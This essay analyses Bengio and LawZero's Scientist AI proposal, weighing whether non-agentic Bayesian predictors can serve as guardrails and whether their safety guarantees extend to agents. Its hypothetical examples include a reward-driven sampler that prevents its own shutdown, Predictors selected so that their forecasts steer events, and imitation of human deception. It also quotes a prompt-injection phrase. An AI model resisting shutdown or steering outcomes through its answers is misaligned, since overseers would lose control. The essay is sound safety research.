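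Bengio and colleagues consider a similar objection in the 2026 paper, that competitive systems may need to run experiments, ask targeted questions and adapt as they go, and that much of this looks like agency. They reply that the system can do these things without an agentic Predictor if the scaffold or a person does the acting. For example, the scaffold could search a database, separate facts from claims in the results, and give them to the Predictor as context. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether its choices improve the approximation of the posterior, never by whether they have a preferred effect on the world.

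This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor can't be part of a useful agent, but a weaker one to the claim about learning. An ordinary agent can improve by trying things and being rewarded for what works, while the Predictor can learn from such attempts only as recorded observations. How much this restriction reduces capability is an empirical question. The power-sampling results on mathematics suggest that search can replace some reinforcement learning, but those problems were short and had easily checked answers.

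Competition also affects which safeguards operators keep. An operator can speed up a scaffolded agent by checking fewer actions, raising the permitted risk or dropping the audit. None of these changes would affect the Predictor's training, so the Predictor could remain honest while the system around it became less safe.

### Bengio's case for a safe agent

Bengio accepts that people want agents. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he says the next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees. He had been working on this recently and had said little about it in public.

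Bengio starts from the idea that an honest predictor can answer questions about actions. We can ask how probable it is that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to decide what to do. The resulting policy would have goals, but people would have stated them openly, and the Predictor would have no hidden goal to distort its estimates. Bengio also says that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantees can be reused for a version trained in a modified way. The guarantee would cover harm that the AI does of its own accord, but not misuse. He acknowledges that someone could still remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

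The 2025 paper gives two further reasons to try. Bengio and colleagues suspect that strong guarantees for an agent will require constraints on how the agent is built, and suggest a Scientist AI turned into an agent as a good place to start. They also think humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one.

The proposal seems plausible as a way to make an agent's goals visible, but it is much less clear that the Predictor's guarantees carry over to the agent. The argument for the Predictor relies on consequence invariance, whereas a policy that pursues a goal has to favor actions for their effects. Bengio could keep the Predictor's training unchanged and derive the policy from its answers, but the existing theorem would then cover only one component of the agent. The July 2026 paper leaves to future work the safety of agents built on the Predictor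 and whether the guarantees still hold when several Predictors interact.

How the policy combines its goals also matters. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 99.9% chance of being safe, while another has chances of 95% and 98%. If success and safety are independent, the joint probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.93. An agent that maximized the joint probability would choose the second action, even though it is twenty times as likely to cause harm, because the calculation treats a failed task and a safety failure as equally bad. A strict enough separate limit on harm could prevent this, but a 5% threshold would allow both actions.

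Searching over actions also brings back the problem of selected errors. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous but gets an excellent score from the Predictor. A million candidates would include about ten of these. If they scored higher than every correctly scored action, the agent would almost always choose one. The Predictor could pass tests on ordinary actions and still be wrong about nearly every action the agent takes. Sampling from the high-scoring actions instead of taking the top one would reduce this effect, but the agent would perform somewhat worse.

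The 2026 paper says that agents also need a conservative default action or policy for when the guardrail rejects an action, but it doesn't specify one. A question-answering system can decline to answer, but an agent may cause harm if it stops halfway through repairing a power grid.

Wiblin doubts Bengio's suggestion that a Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems, because leading companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replies that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Wiblin also reports critics' concern that the approach will be less solid in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while training a system at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio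 answers that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, so people should try several approaches at once. This is a strong reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the guarantee for agents more likely to hold.

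## Which parts of the design the safety case depends on

Honesty and the absence of goals protect against different dangers, because an agent that relies on an honest Predictor can still be dangerous, and a system without goals can still give dangerously wrong answers. The Scientist AI papers usually present the parts of the design together, but we can separate three. The sampling rule chooses each option with probability proportional to its score, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. The epistemic target sets that score by how well a theory explains a fixed dataset, not by what happens in the world after the system answers. Finally, the system has no goals of its own and few means of acting.

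### Three pillars of agency

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that their safety proposal relies on training the system to be non-agentic. Building on work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, they call intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system) the three pillars of agency. Each is a matter of degree. They claim that dangerous agency requires all three, so removing any one should reduce most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

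A self-driving car has a destination and can steer toward it, but it knows too little beyond driving to plan an escape from human control. Bengio and colleagues consider such narrow systems potentially safe, though they warn that several of them could collude.

Bengio and colleagues use a person with locked-in syndrome, who can think but can't act on the world, as an example of intelligence without affordances. The example also suggests how hard it is to remove every affordance, since many people with the condition can communicate by moving their eyes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI in a sealed computer can likewise influence the operators who read its output.

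Bengio and his coauthors regard a language model trained only to predict human text as intelligent but not goal-directed. But developers usually add goals through later training, and a user can supply one in the prompt.

A Scientist AI has to be intelligent, because a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Bengio and colleagues therefore remove its goal-directedness and restrict its affordances (the ways it can act on the world). By their argument either step would be enough, but they take both for redundancy because agency comes in degrees.

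None of the pillars depends on whether a system samples or maximizes. The epistemic target helps restrict affordances, because a system that must report the one correct probability can't choose an answer for its effects. But any rule that determines a single answer would remove that choice, even a rule to report whatever the MAP theory predicts.

The 2025 design also limits what the system can learn about its own situation. The 2026 Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own released answers, so the safety case depends less on the Predictor's ignorance and more on its having no preference among those effects.

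### Changing one part at a time

Each row of this table changes one thing about the full design.

| System | What changes | Risk that returns | What fails in the published argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact averager | It adds up every theory's contribution and never samples | None, though the calculation is usually infeasible | Nothing |
| MAP scientist | It uses only the most probable theory | Overconfident approval of harmful actions | The posterior as training target, and epistemic caution |
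| Plan sampler | It scores plans by their results in the world | Pursuit of a goal, though not always by the best plan | The fixed training objective and consequence invariance |
| Selected Predictor | Developers choose among trained versions by their effects in use | Answers that steer events | Consequence invariance, and so the reason to expect that training won't favor dangerous Predictors |
| Predictor in an action loop | An operator turns its answers into actions | Harm in pursuit of the operator's goal | Nothing about the Predictor, but the theorem doesn't cover the whole system |
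| Text predictor | It learns from raw text instead of contextualized data | Imitation of human deception and self-preservation | The separation of facts from claims |

Leaving out the random draws doesn't make the system less safe if it can still give every theory its proper weight. The MAP scientist uses only one theory and ignores the others. In the three-theory example, it therefore estimates a 1% probability of harm instead of 18.8%.

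A system that uses only one theory, instead of the full posterior, still has no goals. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, because shuffling the possible futures leaves the dataset and the prior probabilities unchanged. The shuffling also leaves the theories unchanged, so the same proof works for a system that uses only one of them. They note that a Predictor that always gives the same answer would also be consequence-invariant, and that some non-Bayesian methods probably would be too.

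But the MAP scientist's errors can form a pattern. Suppose theory C is that a new pesticide builds up in groundwater, and 50 towns ask separately whether they can use it. The MAP scientist reports 1% each time and approves all 50 requests. If each approval had an independent 1% chance of being an error, the chance of all 50 being errors would be 10^−100, but neglecting theory C makes that outcome certain.

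The 2026 argument relies on such coordinated errors being rare among Predictors with a similar training loss. But if developers trained toward the MAP theory instead of the posterior, nearly every Predictor close to the target would make the same 50 errors.

The plan sampler keeps the proportional rule but applies it to a different kind of score. If it receives a reward of 1 for letting its operators shut it down and 2 for preventing them, it will prevent a shutdown two thirds of the time. Over five such decisions, it has a 1 − (1/3)⁵, or 99.6%, chance of preventing at least one shutdown. It is goal-directed by the 2025 definition because it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Proportional sampling makes it less consistent than a maximizer, but this gives little protection if one successful attempt is enough.

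Developers can also introduce a preference without changing the training target, by selecting among trained models. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. Training on a fixed dataset does not reward a Predictor for making its own forecasts come true. Selection could, if developers tested 1,000 trained versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often. This could multiply the chance of keeping a dangerous version by up to 1,000, for example from one in a million to one in a thousand. Training loss would do little to reveal the danger, because every version might be close to the posterior.

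In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to keep such preferences out of the training objective. Developers would fit the Predictor's beliefs about the past to the data, then train its forecasts to follow from those beliefs, and prevent corrections to the forecasts from altering the beliefs. They haven't yet analyzed whether this satisfies the formal version of consequence invariance. The method also wouldn't stop developers from choosing among finished versions of the Predictor, so the requirement has to cover that step separately.

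Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that when an operator puts the Predictor in an action loop, the whole system may be an agent even though the Predictor isn't. Their argument that a good Predictor would retain everything it needs to reproduce an ordinary language model's predictions suggests that this could happen easily. A program could ask the Predictor how probable each possible next word in a text is, sample a word according to those probabilities, and repeat. If the question described the writer as a determined hacker, the program would write what such a hacker might write, and so behave like an agent even if every probability were correct.

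Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that even a calibrated system can be deceptive if it predicts the wrong thing. Suppose 90% of advertisements for a food supplement claim that it improves memory. A text predictor that gives this claim a 90% chance of appearing in the next advertisement is perfectly calibrated, even if the supplement does nothing. If someone used the predictor to write advertisements, it would repeat the claim nine times out of ten. The epistemic target therefore has to be the probability that a claim is true, not the probability that people will write it.

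Contextualization may also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that an AI will read. According to LawZero, the Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that somebody wrote those words. This protection comes from how the system represents its data, so it would work equally well without posterior sampling.

### What the 2026 argument assumes

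In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues list four ingredients of their safety argument: the theorem that bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor, the rarity of such Predictors at each level of loss, consequence invariance, and a neutral prior and dataset. The argument for accuracy adds several more assumptions. The table below sorts the main premises by whether they involve the posterior or sampling.

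| Premise | Does it need the posterior? | Does it need sampling? |
|---|---|---|
| The data separate facts from claims | No | No |
| The same causal laws hold in the past and the future | No | No |
| The prior includes a correct theory, and the data are informative | Yes | No |
| The prior and the dataset are neutral | Yes, because they determine it | No |
| Training has a single best answer to every question | Yes, as that answer | No |
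| Confident errors become rare | Yes, as the standard of comparison | No |
| Unobserved facts help to explain what people say | Yes, to weigh the explanations | Only as a shortcut |
| No training signal depends on the effects of the answers | No | No |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at each level of loss | Yes, to define both loss and danger | No |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Only to define danger | No |
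| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Yes | No |
| People audit the criteria that the scaffold uses | No | No |

Sampling serves only as a quick way to average over the unobserved facts that the Explainer suggests. The 2025 design needs sampling more in practice because its inference machine learns from sampled theories, but the purpose is still to approximate an average.

The 2026 argument involves two other kinds of randomness, neither of which draws theories in proportion to their posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues measure how rare dangerous Predictors are among randomly initialized networks. They also suggest that adding noise during training might keep it from concentrating on dangerous Predictors by accident, though they haven't studied the effect.

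The proof of the theorem would work with almost any training loss, because it uses the loss only to sort Predictors into groups. The posterior matters to the theorem's meaning because a Predictor counts as dangerous if the posterior estimate of the harm from deploying it is high enough. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare also assumes that Predictors close to the target are safe. If the target itself were dangerous, a low loss would be a sign of danger.

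Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that dangerous Predictors will be rare after training. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This argument assumes nothing about which Predictors training favors along the way, but it gives no guarantee for a Predictor that falls short of the limit, as every real one will. As our trust in the claims about training falls, the safety case therefore depends more on the Predictor matching the posterior almost exactly.

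LawZero's plain-language case for the design relies on contextualized data, a training signal that doesn't depend on consequences, and the guardrail. It doesn't mention posterior sampling. LawZero adds that the result is neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it doesn't care about the principle.

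### The case for putting coverage first

A system with no preference about harm can prevent it only by recognizing it. This is the best reason to think that the posterior, rather than the absence of goals, is central to the design. A Predictor that answered 50% to every question would be consequence-invariant but of little use as a guardrail. The guardrail works because it gives weight to every plausible theory, including those that predict harm. The pesticide example supports this view, because neglecting one theory produced the kind of coordinated error that, according to the 2026 argument, marks a dangerous Predictor.

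The posterior may also help keep the system honest. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect the leading theories to include facts about the world, because one fact can explain many separate claims. Suppose 500 sources report that a certain compound conducts electricity. Explaining each report separately takes 500 bits, even at only one bit per report. A theory in which the compound does conduct electricity might need 20 bits to explain them all. A simplicity prior would then favor that theory by a factor of 2^480, and the system would have a strong reason to represent the fact as well as the reports.

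But a short theory that explains many claims isn't always true. The 500 sources might all have copied one mistaken press release, and that explanation would also take few bits to describe. Researchers would need measurements or independent experiments to tell which explanation is right. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations dominate, and say researchers should test this assumption in any real system. For instance, they could check, across different contexts, that the system's answers about whether a claim is true are consistent with its answers about whether people assert it.

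Bengio and colleagues' own plans suggest that coverage isn't sufficient. The short-term guardrail in the 2025 paper, a fine-tuned language model that generates explanations of how a request could lead to harm, would provide some of the coverage needed. They still want to replace it with a system trained from scratch, because a model that began by imitating people might have absorbed human-like agency.

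Coverage is the main thing that lets the guardrail recognize danger in another AI's plans. But it gives limited protection against a Predictor with a hidden goal, which could still misreport the few answers that its goal depends on. Preventing the guardrail itself from becoming dangerous therefore depends more on how developers train and select it.

### Objections from outside

Outside critics tend to object to the absence of goals or the epistemic target, not the sampling rule. One objection is that a system can be dangerous without having goals or acting on its own. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the most promising answer might include building an AI agent to work on the problem, and that person could then build the agent even though the Scientist AI can't.

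The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, but to do so it would have to predict the behavior of an agent that doesn't exist yet. It could refuse any answer that might help someone build a more capable AI, but this would also block much of the safety research that Bengio and colleagues hope a Scientist AI could support. They want it to help scientists find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

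The three pillars may also be less separate than they look. A sufficiently intelligent system might find means of acting that its designers overlooked, such as persuading the people who read its answers. This is a good reason not to rely on restricted affordances alone. It is a weaker reason to expect the system to have goals, because knowing how to persuade people doesn't by itself give it a goal. The objection would extend to goals if training for intelligence tended to produce them as a by-product, and the 2026 argument is meant to bound that possibility.

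Some critics also doubt that anyone can construct a formal language that maps reliably onto the real world. Training without human data would be difficult, but a system trained on human data might learn to play human characters, including malicious ones. The 2026 design partly addresses these problems by using statements in natural language and recording most human writing as claims by particular people. The design's success depends on a contextualizer that can identify which statements to record as claims across an enormous dataset. Bengio and colleagues have not yet provided one, and they acknowledge that someone could attack the contextualizer.

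Paul Christiano's argument about manipulators inside simple theories would apply even to a system that had perfect data and reached the posterior exactly. It is the most direct objection to choosing the posterior as the target. Better sampling wouldn't help, because an accurate sampler would reproduce the manipulators' weight in the posterior.

A practical objection is that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, since several causal models can fit the same observations. An agent could give a drug to some patients at random and compare the results, but a Scientist AI has to learn from the data it receives.

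The 2026 dataset would contain results from medical studies and other measurements, so the system could learn from randomized trials that people have already run. Bengio and colleagues also require that causes not come later than their effects, which rules out many causal models. When several models still fit the data, the posterior keeps them all, and the guardrail can take their disagreement into account. This is an advantage over a system that settles on one causal model.

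The drawback is that someone else has to run the experiments that would settle the remaining questions. A rival system that designs and runs its own experiments might learn faster, which adds to the commercial pressure that Gwern Branwen describes. Falling behind would also be a safety problem. If a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, a Scientist AI that learns more slowly than the leading agents could fail to recognize which of their plans are dangerous, even if it remained honest and free of goals.
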